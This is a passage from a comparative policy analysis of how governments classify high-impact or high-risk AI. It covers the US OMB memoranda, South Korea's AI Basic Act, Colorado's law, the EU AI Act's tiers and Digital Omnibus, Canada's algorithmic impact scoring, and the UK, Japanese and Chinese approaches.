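Waivers, by contrast, barely changed. The grounds for them are the same in both memoranda, almost word for word, and the chief AI officer still has to decide personally, report to OMB and recertify each waiver every year. *Emerging Technology*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the 2025 approach as a "more flexible, agency-driven model", and some commentary extends that description to waivers, but the extra flexibility is in determinations.

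### The security framework that used the phrase first

The Biden administration had already used the phrase "high-impact" for military and intelligence systems, which neither OMB memorandum covers. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied it to AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy or safety, among other things. This October 2024 definition covered both safety and rights, which the administration had put in separate categories that March.

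The framework applied both of OMB's 2024 lists to activities that took place in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. It added other uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. It also banned some uses, including any that would remove a human from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The framework required every high-impact system to be checked, where applicable, for significant differences in performance between demographic groups. It required notice of an adverse decision only for a separate category of AI that affected federal personnel, including service members, civil servants and people with a job offer.

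The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, rescinded the 2024 security memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 doesn't name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out part of the 2024 memorandum. NSPM-11 also ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The government doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

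In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the directive of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The directive does require testing and forbid unlawful surveillance, but it has no category of uses that need extra care, so any such category depends on the missing policy.

### South Korea's version for companies

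South Korea applies a similar idea to private companies. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines high-impact AI as a system that operates in a listed field and could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights. The listed fields include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices and transport, as well as hiring, loan screening, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. A dam controller and a hiring tool can therefore fall into the same category, as they can under M-25-21.

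OMB's list only creates a presumption that a use is high-impact, and an unlisted use still qualifies if it meets the definition. In Korea, a system must be in a listed field to be high-impact, although the government can add fields by presidential decree. The Korean approach gives companies more certainty but can miss a dangerous use that nobody thought to list. A Korean company that is unsure can also ask the science ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact, whereas US agencies decide for themselves.

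Companies covered by South Korea's high-impact category must manage risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and be ready to explain results as far as is technically feasible. They must also tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact AI. South Korea imposed this notice duty without creating a separate rights category, though the duty is weaker than notice of an adverse decision because it doesn't tell a rejected applicant that the AI counted against her.

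### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado's 2024 act defined a "consequential decision" as one with a significant effect on a consumer's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of those services. This covers roughly the same areas as OMB's rights-impacting category. The act didn't merge safety with rights, because it doesn't cover systems such as dam controllers, which make no decisions about consumers. Like M-25-21, though, it applies a single test to important decisions in many different sectors.

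Colorado legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it could take effect. The new law still covers consequential decisions, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as narrower and focused on transparency. OMB, by contrast, removed individual notice from its revised policy.

Federal efforts to override state AI laws, known as pre-emption, were part of the background. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

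An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. The order may have made Colorado's legislators more willing to retreat, but they had already postponed the act in August 2025, four months before it was issued. The replacement will take effect unless Congress, a court or Colorado stops it. Pre-emption wouldn't affect M-25-21, which governs the federal government's conduct. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would have a high-impact category for its agencies but no general equivalent for its companies.

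### What a single category gains

A single category helps mainly by removing an agency's incentive to argue for the classification with lighter duties. VA's chief AI officer, for example, would gain nothing by arguing that REACH VET affects only safety, because safety systems would have no lighter set of duties. An agency would also make one determination instead of two, though this probably saves less work than it seems to, because the 2024 categories shared most of their practices and officials could check both definitions at the same time.

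A single category also deals better with harms that are both physical and unfair. Under M-25-21, the impact assessment for a federal self-driving vehicle must cover civil rights as well as safety. However, OMB weakened the discrimination test when it extended the category, so the agency must consider possible discrimination but doesn't have to measure whether the vehicle detects some pedestrians less reliably than others.

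Supporters also say that other governments can copy one definition and one list more easily than two definitions with different duties attached. That is plausible, but South Korea's AI Basic Act is poor evidence for it, because the legislature passed the Act in December 2024, before OMB merged its two categories. The Act is better evidence that governments can arrive at a combined category independently.

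There is some reason to think the category will last. *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds the "same DNA" in the Biden and Trump policies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told IAPP that the similarities show a growing consensus. Administrations of both parties have now used the phrase "high-impact", which may make the next one less likely to drop it.

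### Did the merger remove the rights duties?

Merging the categories didn't require OMB to drop notice, the opt-out and proper discrimination testing, though critics can point out that M-25-21 did both at once, which suggests a link. The 2024 security framework required testing for disparities across its whole high-impact category, and South Korea requires advance notice across its own. OMB could have kept notice and discrimination testing in M-25-21 by requiring notice for adverse decisions about individuals and testing for any system whose performance might differ between groups.

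The critics have a stronger point about the vague conditions that a mixed category tends to produce, such as "when appropriate" in the duty to offer appeals, but drafters can write more exact ones. "When the decision denies a person a benefit" would cover the housing applicant and exclude the dam, and an agency would find it much harder to dispute.

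## The case for risk tiers: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and sets different rules for each level. A single category such as high-impact AI gives a government two choices for any use, full safeguards or none. With tiers, a government can ban some uses, demand thorough checks of others, and require a company with a customer-service chatbot only to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

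### Four tiers

| Tier | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or in schools; "nudification" apps | Nobody may sell or use AI for this |
| High-risk systems | CV-sorting software; exam scoring; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Testing, documentation, human oversight and monitoring, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots; image generators | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, or mark the output as AI-made |
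| Everything else | Spam filters; most video games | Almost none |

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the law, lists nine prohibited practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, which covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

The lowest tier is almost unregulated, and a diagram in the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025) marks it as "not regulated". Providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) and deployers (the organizations that use them) must still take some steps to support AI literacy among their staff, whatever the tier. General-purpose models have separate rules, based on their capabilities.

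A system's tier depends more on its use than on its technology. The Act bans software that reads emotions from employees' faces, unless its purpose is medical or safety-related, which makes it high-risk instead. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in her own passport isn't high-risk. If the gate also compares her face with a criminal database, it becomes a remote biometric identification system, which is at least high-risk. The police may use such systems live in public places only in exceptional cases.

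### Safety and rights inside the high-risk tier

The AI Act has one high-risk tier with two routes into it, and these roughly match the distinction OMB made in 2024 between safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI.

The safety route is based on product law. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the Act's classification rules, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (usually a check by an outside body) before sale. Annex I includes the laws on lifts, toys and medical devices. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component. A suicide-risk model like REACH VET would probably count as high-risk by this route if a company sold it in Europe, because EU law treats much diagnostic software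 as a medical device.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education
4. employment
5. essential services and benefits
6. law enforcement
7. migration and border control
8. justice and elections

Only specific uses within each area count. Most concern decisions about people, such as who gets a school place, a loan or asylum. But the list also covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and software that decides which emergency calls to answer first. A controller for a hydroelectric dam would therefore probably qualify under the same annex as exam-scoring software.

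Annex III is exhaustive, unlike OMB's list of presumed uses, so it doesn't cover an unlisted use until the Commission adds it. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the member states can block. Private renting is not listed separately, so a landlord's scoring tool is high-risk only if it amounts to a creditworthiness assessment.

The basic duties are the same for both routes. This avoids a gap in the 2024 US scheme, where an agency could skip the discrimination test for AI that affected only safety. EU providers must look for bias "likely to affect the health and safety of persons" as well as bias that leads to discrimination. The maker of a medical device must therefore check whether it works worse for women, even if nobody would call its readings decisions. Self-driving cars are an exception for now because they fall under Section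 B of Annex I, whose products follow the law of their own sector. Carmakers will have this duty only once the EU writes it into vehicle rules.

### How a listed system can leave the tier

On its own, Annex III would cover some low-risk software, such as a program that sorts school applications by year group. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a listed system if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Systems on the product route don't qualify for this exemption.

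To qualify, a system must meet one of four conditions. The examples come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | Qualifies | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) It improves the result of human work that is already complete | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
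| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Spotting inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) It performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending what to do about the claim |

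A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to qualify for the exemption. The European Commission does not expect the provider to assess separately whether the system is dangerous, but it wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. It also rules out the exemption when a company splits a ranking tool into small modules that each look procedural but whose joint output materially influences a decision. The same applies to AI agents that work together.

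Next, the provider must check for profiling, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her reliability or her likely performance at work. Suppose an employer uses software to check whether its recruiters are departing from company policy. The software could qualify under condition (c), but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk, even though it never evaluates an applicant.

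A provider that still thinks its system qualifies must document its reasoning before putting it on the market. The document should describe the system's purpose, identify the Annex III use, explain which condition applies and show that the system does not profile people. National authorities can ask for the document at any time.

Finally, the provider must register the system in a public EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, kept this step but shortened the form. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but they no longer have to summarize their grounds or list the countries where the system is on sale. A job applicant could therefore find out which condition a company relied on to claim an exemption, but not its reasons for thinking the condition applies. The US rules are more open on this point because agencies must publish a summary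 of their reasons when they make a determination.

The provider makes all these judgements itself. The main check is the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. It can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine the provider for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Take a company that sells software to recruiters. The software reads CVs, compares them with a job description and displays the five best candidates.

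The classification starts from the intended purpose, meaning the use described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The purpose is obvious here, but it would be less obvious if the company sold a general-purpose chatbot whose terms of service forbade its use in hiring. The European Commission would not accept that disclaimer if the company's advertisements showed the chatbot sorting CVs.

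Annex III covers recruitment and specifically mentions software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The company would not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3). Ranking people involves a judgement about them, so the task isn't narrow and procedural. It isn't preparatory either, because the software evaluates each applicant rather than supplying general information. No human has yet completed an assessment that the software could improve or compare with past ones. And since the software predicts how well each applicant would suit a job, it almost certainly profiles them, which would rule out the exemption even if one of these conditions were met.

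Under the draft guidelines, the system is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule its ranking, because the ranking is still "a primary input for decision-making". By contrast, the Office of Personnel Management's 2026 advice to US agencies relied on an official's independent review to keep most hiring tools out of the high-impact category. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't cite that oversight to avoid the category.

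Fairly small changes to the product would change its classification. If the software only scheduled interviews, or checked that a lawyer belonged to the bar, it would still be in Annex III but could avoid high-risk status under condition (a). A tool that extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database could also avoid it, provided the tool doesn't score anyone. If a jobseeker used the software herself to rank vacancies, it would fall outside Annex III, since the employer has no control over it. But if an employment agency's caseworkers used similar software to decide which vacancies to show her, it would be high-risk.

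These answers are provisional. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted one by early December.

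### What providers and deployers must do

The provider of the ranking tool has to do most of its work before selling it. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require it to:

- manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use
- train and test it on relevant, sufficiently representative data, and look for harmful bias
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits
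- design it so that a person can oversee it and stop it
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack

The provider also needs a quality management system. Before selling the tool, it must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and register the tool. The provider carries out this assessment itself for nearly everything in Annex III, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Once the tool is on sale, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents.

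An employer that buys the tool has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, monitor the results and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. An applicant who is turned down can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in the decision. M-25-21 gives such an applicant no right to the notice or the explanation.

Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance. The assessment has to cover:

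- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- who will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. The questionnaire template that the Commission's AI Office has to provide must now allow for this reuse.

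Not every deployer has to write this assessment. A city council that used the ranking tool to hire staff would have to, but a supermarket chain that used it on far more applicants would not. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which the deployer must give up the system, so it does not require the deployer to weigh benefits against risks, as OMB's 2024 requirements did.

The duties to individuals reintroduce the distinction between safety and rights. The rights assessment and the right to an explanation do not apply to systems on the product route or to the critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III. The EU's approach therefore resembles OMB's 2024 design, in which every covered system gets the same testing and people get extra protection when a decision is about them.

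### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

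An exemption for older systems makes the delay matter more. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of its ranking tool before December 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, although software firms may find it hard to do so for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

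The Omnibus also moved machinery, including industrial robots, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. AI that keeps a robot arm from hitting a worker can still be high-risk, but the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the product laws left in Section A, the Commission has until August 2027 to identify requirements that duplicate the Act's, so that manufacturers don't have to satisfy both.

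These changes move part of the safety work to product regulators who already know the machines. If the EU continues this way, the Act's own high-risk rules will mostly cover the uses in Annex III, and so will mostly concern rights.

### Certainty, one market and proportion

The best argument for the EU's tiers is that a company can find out its duties before it builds anything. It checks a closed list, and if its product isn't there, the high-risk duties don't apply. OMB's definition depends on whether an effect is "significant", which two agencies could judge differently for the same software. That is tolerable when an agency regulates itself, but a company that faces fines can fairly expect to know the rule in advance.

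A single list also makes it easier to sell across the EU. The European Commission stresses that classification has the same effect in every member state, so the vendor of the ranking tool can prepare one set of documents for 27 countries. An American vendor has to deal separately with Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions. EU rules are not completely uniform, however, because member states may still give workers stronger protection against their employers' AI.

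Tiers also keep the burden in proportion to the risk. Most AI used in the eight areas is not high-risk, and most AI outside them is subject to almost no requirements. In the highest tier, the EU can ban a practice, which OMB declined to do in 2024.

Annex III describes uses rather than technologies, and the Commission must review it every year. This is the EU's answer to OMB's objection that no list could keep up.

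So far, though, the EU has not delivered much certainty. The draft guidelines take nearly 150 pages to explain Annex III, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only that summer that the date had moved. The Commission also expects the rules to make people trust AI and use it more. That may happen, but there can't be much evidence of it until the high-risk duties apply.

### Can product law protect rights?

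Product regulators ask whether a manufacturer has reduced the chance of failure to an acceptable level. Some legal scholars think this is the wrong question to ask about a right. Suppose the ranking tool treats 99 applicants in 100 correctly and marks down the last because of her disability. An engineer might discuss whether that failure rate was tolerable for a lift or a toaster, but the applicant has suffered discrimination even though the tool treated the other 99 correctly.

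There is also a more practical objection. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that under the Commission's original proposal, standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the detailed rules, and providers would then assess themselves against those rules. The final Act kept both features. A provider also can't foresee everything a deployer will do. For example, whether the ranking tool harms anyone depends partly on whether recruiters ever look past the first five names.

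Supporters of the Act reply that it adds to the law on rights and doesn't replace it. The applicant can still sue under equality law, and data protection law still applies to her CV. She usually lacks evidence, because one rejected person can't see how the software treated everyone else. A provider that tests the tool on thousands of CVs can find a pattern that no single applicant could. Equality bodies can then obtain the provider's documents, though since the Omnibus the Act lets them request these only through the market surveillance authority, not directly from the company.

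This reply is good where the harm is a bias in the software, but much weaker where the harm comes from how an employer uses the software, because private employers don't have to write a rights assessment. Extending Article 27 to every deployer that uses AI to hire or fire people would answer a good part of the objection, though it would also mean more paperwork for businesses.

### Is too much high-risk?

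Many businesses worry that the high-risk tier is too broad, and the EU's legislators have partly agreed. In the Omnibus, the EU acknowledged that the Act's definition of a "safety component" risked extending the tier "beyond what is justified". The new text excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift should now be outside the tier. The change is modest, because any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its purpose.

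On the rights side, the European Commission's draft guidelines read some entries very broadly. For example, they treat a website that helps consumers find a self-employed person for odd jobs as a high-risk recruitment system if it uses AI to rank the people listed. This has some basis, since a plumber who always appears on the fourth page will get little work. But a small start-up with a list of local plumbers would need much the same risk management and documentation as a company whose software screens applicants for a national employer. The Omnibus lets smaller firms use simplified forms, which reduces the burden but doesn't remove it.

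Ball and Ramakrishnan used targeted job advertising as their example of overreach in the Texas bill HB 1709. The EU deliberately included it in Annex III, reasoning that people can't apply for jobs they never hear about. The draft leaves out advertisements placed by context alone, such as a nursing job on a nursing website. That exception seems sensible, because anyone who visits the site can see the advertisement.

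The Omnibus did not change Annex III or the four exit conditions. The Commission can remove a use from the list. It can also add an exit condition, but only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It will probably have little such evidence before December 2027, when providers have to start documenting their systems.

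## The case for scoring each system, and the case for no general category

The EU's list imposes the same duties on every tool that ranks job applicants, however many people it screens. Canada's federal government instead scores each system that helps it make decisions about people and sets safeguards according to the score. The United Kingdom and Japan have no general category of risky AI and rely mostly on existing law, while China writes separate rules for particular technologies.

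### How Canada scores a system

Canada launched the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. It covers any tool that federal officials use to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client", meaning a decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only support such a decision, which makes the scope broader than the US "principal basis" test. The directive covers simple rule-based software as well as machine learning, but it doesn't cover a dam controller, which makes no decisions about clients.

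The responsible official completes an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when design begins and again before launch, and then publishes the final results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, allocates the points as follows.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
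| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise deduct nothing.
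3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Level I runs from 0 to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV from 76 to 100.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 96, or 57 per cent, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 81.6, or 48 per cent, and it drops to Level II. With 61, it stays at Level III. The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is near the bottom of a level.

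The level then determines how much the department must do. These are the main differences in the directive's 2023 text:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | The same, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
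| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human must make the final decision | As Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. For a Level I system, it only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At the higher levels, it must give the client an explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. Some duties apply at every level, including bias testing, monitoring and telling people how to challenge a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 aimed to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

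### A benefits model that scored 30

Canada's employment department built a model to help clear a backlog of Employment Insurance recalculations. When new information arrives about a claim, an officer may have to work out the benefit again, and this happens about 300,000 times a year. The model predicts whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change and assign officers to the rest.

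In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model has a raw score of 30:

| Answers about | Points |
|---|---|
| The consequence of not deploying the system | 2 |
| The type of decision (social assistance) | 1 |
| Partial automation | 2 |
| How reversible and how brief the effects are | 2 |
| Five kinds of impact, each "little to no impact" | 5 |
| Data, including personal information, multiple sources and links to other IT systems | 18 |
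| **Total** | **30** |

The mitigation score was 29, too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30. That put the model in Level I under the questionnaire then in use, which had different questions from today's. The department therefore didn't need to notify claimants, get a peer review or keep a human in each decision.

Some of the answers are debatable. The officials answered "No" when asked whether the clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high, and each answer scored zero. They expected little or no effect on anyone's economic interests. Yet they also wrote that the model was right about 90 per cent of the time when identifying claims with no change, and that in the worst case it would miss someone owed a higher benefit, which an unemployed person might well consider an economic effect.

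They also contradicted themselves. They reported that the model would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points, but also that its information stayed in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a mitigation point.

The department has safeguards. Officers check a random sample of the claims that the model expects not to change, and they will do the recalculation if a claimant asks about her file. But a claimant who receives no notice may never think to ask.

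### What scoring does well

A score can reflect differences of degree that a list misses. To score a system, officials must consider how long a decision's effects will last, whether they can be reversed, and how sensitive the data are. Two systems that serve the same purpose can therefore have different duties. A department with a low-risk tool can avoid safeguards designed for a dangerous one without arguing that the tool falls outside the rules.

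Because departments publish their answers, outsiders can also see how each system got its level. Anyone can read the benefits assessment and challenge the "No" on vulnerable clients. The public summary of a US determination gives the agency's conclusion and reasons, but US agencies don't all have to answer the same 106 questions.

This openness has been useful in immigration cases. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) describes how Will Tao, an immigration lawyer, found an analysis of effects on different groups published alongside the assessment of a work-permit tool. The analysis helped him and his colleagues learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants. Tao, who had previously criticized the assessment process, called this disclosure "unheard of".

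There is also weak evidence that the Canadian questionnaire makes people think. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, divided 38 students into teams and gave each team one of three questionnaires to complete for an imagined video chatbot. Students who used the Canadian questionnaire showed the largest average rise in how much responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts, 0.42 points. But the groups were small, the researchers ran no significance tests, and students in an 80-minute class were not under pressure to launch a product.

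### Do departments comply?

Canadian departments had published only 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half for systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). A few months earlier, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* had reported 18. The Treasury Board explained that many federal uses of AI have no direct impact on individuals or businesses and so don't need an assessment.

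The government's first AI register, released in November 2025, partly supports this explanation. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register and found that departments use 86 per cent of them internally, for work such as searching documents. But internal software can still affect the public. The benefits model, a tool for officers, influences whose claim they look at.

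About 21 per cent of the registered systems, or roughly 88, use personal information. The gap between 88 systems and 22 assessments is large enough to need explaining, but it doesn't prove that departments are breaking the rules. Some of the systems don't help make decisions about people, and the directive doesn't yet apply to the many still in development. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa noted that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "(and some are)". She suggested linking each system to its assessment, which would let anyone see which assessments are missing.

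*CIMM* (2023), IRCC's reply to a parliamentary question, reported a perfect compliance score in the latest government management review and no findings of non-compliance. This is evidence that IRCC completes the process, but it doesn't establish that the answers in its assessments are right.

### Can officials get the level they want?

Officials score their own systems and can see the level their answers produce. One student in Johnson and Heidari's study wanted the tool to show "what alternative choices would result in a lower score". The student was confused about the scoring and probably meant no harm, but a manager who wanted to avoid Level III could use the same feature to choose answers that lower the score.

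The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who don't know the answer to a risk question to select the option with the lowest score. A team that hasn't investigated a danger can therefore score lower than one that has investigated and found it. Telling officials to select the highest-scoring option would be safer, because a team could then lower its score by investigating.

Mitigation points have a different weakness. Another student pointed out that many of the questions cover whether a procedure exists but don't specify what it should contain. A department could earn points for a perfunctory bias test as well as a thorough one.

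The main check is peer review, which can be substantial. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes how data scientists from the foreign ministry examined both the system and IRCC's assessment of it. But peer review starts at Level II, so if officials underestimate a system's risks enough to place it in Level I, nobody outside the team has to review their answers. Kaye reports that departments don't have to work with the Treasury Board's specialists either, and that the Board's official in charge of responsible AI acknowledged that the quality of assessments varies.

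None of this shows that Canadian officials have manipulated scores. The benefits assessment seems to reflect optimism and haste more than deceit. But an optimistic answer lowers the score as much as a dishonest one. Canada should therefore have someone independent check the answers in every assessment, even if it reserves full peer review for the higher levels.

### The United Kingdom and Japan: no general category

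In a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies because the same technology can be dangerous in one use and harmless in another. Software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery, for example, can be low-risk even if the machinery is part of critical infrastructure. The government also worried that heavy rules would discourage innovation. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including safety, fairness and a way to contest harmful decisions, but didn't put them into law.

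The Labour government elected in 2024 kept this approach for most AI. It promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. In October 2025 it proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could test products under temporarily relaxed rules.

Even so, British law has a general category of decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people can contest a decision and ask for human intervention if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and was made without meaningful human involvement. This resembles the US rights-impacting category, but it depends on data protection law and applies to any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it counts as AI.

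Japan's legislature passed its AI law in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Ministers worried that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and they wanted to make it the easiest country in the world for both. They thought existing laws and voluntary guidelines could handle most harms. The law therefore has no risk tiers and no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and issue guidance. The national plan that the cabinet adopted under the law in December 2025 also has promoting AI as a central aim.

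### China: rules for each technology

China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms (in force since 2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI services (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025). The generative AI measures state the government's aim as balancing development with security, and call for supervision by category and grade. Separate rules let regulators respond quickly to a new technology, without waiting for a comprehensive AI law.

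These rules repeatedly require services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. This requirement partly reflects the government's concern with political control, a concern absent from the Canadian questionnaire.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not law, comes closer to a general scheme. Its second version, published in September 2025, proposes grading risk from low to extremely severe, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is deployed. A regulator could use these grades to decide which systems to inspect first, but a company's legal duties still come from the separate rules.

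### What sector regulators know and what they miss

Sector regulators already understand the harm, which is the best argument for relying on them. A medical device regulator has doctors and engineers who can judge whether a diagnostic tool is safe, and it can order the manufacturer to withdraw an unsafe one. If a general AI law also applied, the manufacturer might have to document the same risks twice. The EU partly accepted this argument by moving AI in machinery back under machinery law in 2026.

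This works only where there is a regulator. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, warned that recruitment and employment have no dedicated regulator with overall responsibility for AI. A rejected applicant in Britain could complain to the data protection regulator about how an employer used her CV, or bring a discrimination claim to a tribunal. But neither body would routinely check a hiring tool before employers used it, as a medical regulator checks a device.

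China's rules leave a different gap, because their scope depends on the technology and on who can use it. The generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a company that uses a language model only internally, even if it uses the model to decide which employees to dismiss.

General-purpose models are hard to handle with either scoring or sector rules. Students who applied the Canadian questionnaire to a general-purpose chatbot found that the questions assumed one team was building a model and applying it to a single purpose. Under sector rules, if a bank, a hospital and a school all buy the same model and it has a hidden fault, each regulator may see a few odd cases and treat them as a local problem. None may have the power to make the developer fix the fault.

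## The case for regulating the most powerful models, whatever their use

Supporters of rules for the most powerful models want the law to cover a model because of its power, whoever uses it. They argue that if a bank, a hospital and a school all buy the same faulty model, the company that made it is best placed to fix it. They also argue that a powerful model could do its worst damage before anyone puts it to a use that a regulator has listed.

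### What a list of uses misses

A regulator can check whether a tenant-scoring tool does its one job fairly. But the same large language model can draft a letter, fix payroll software and answer questions about growing viruses, and its developer can't name every use in advance because customers keep finding new ones.

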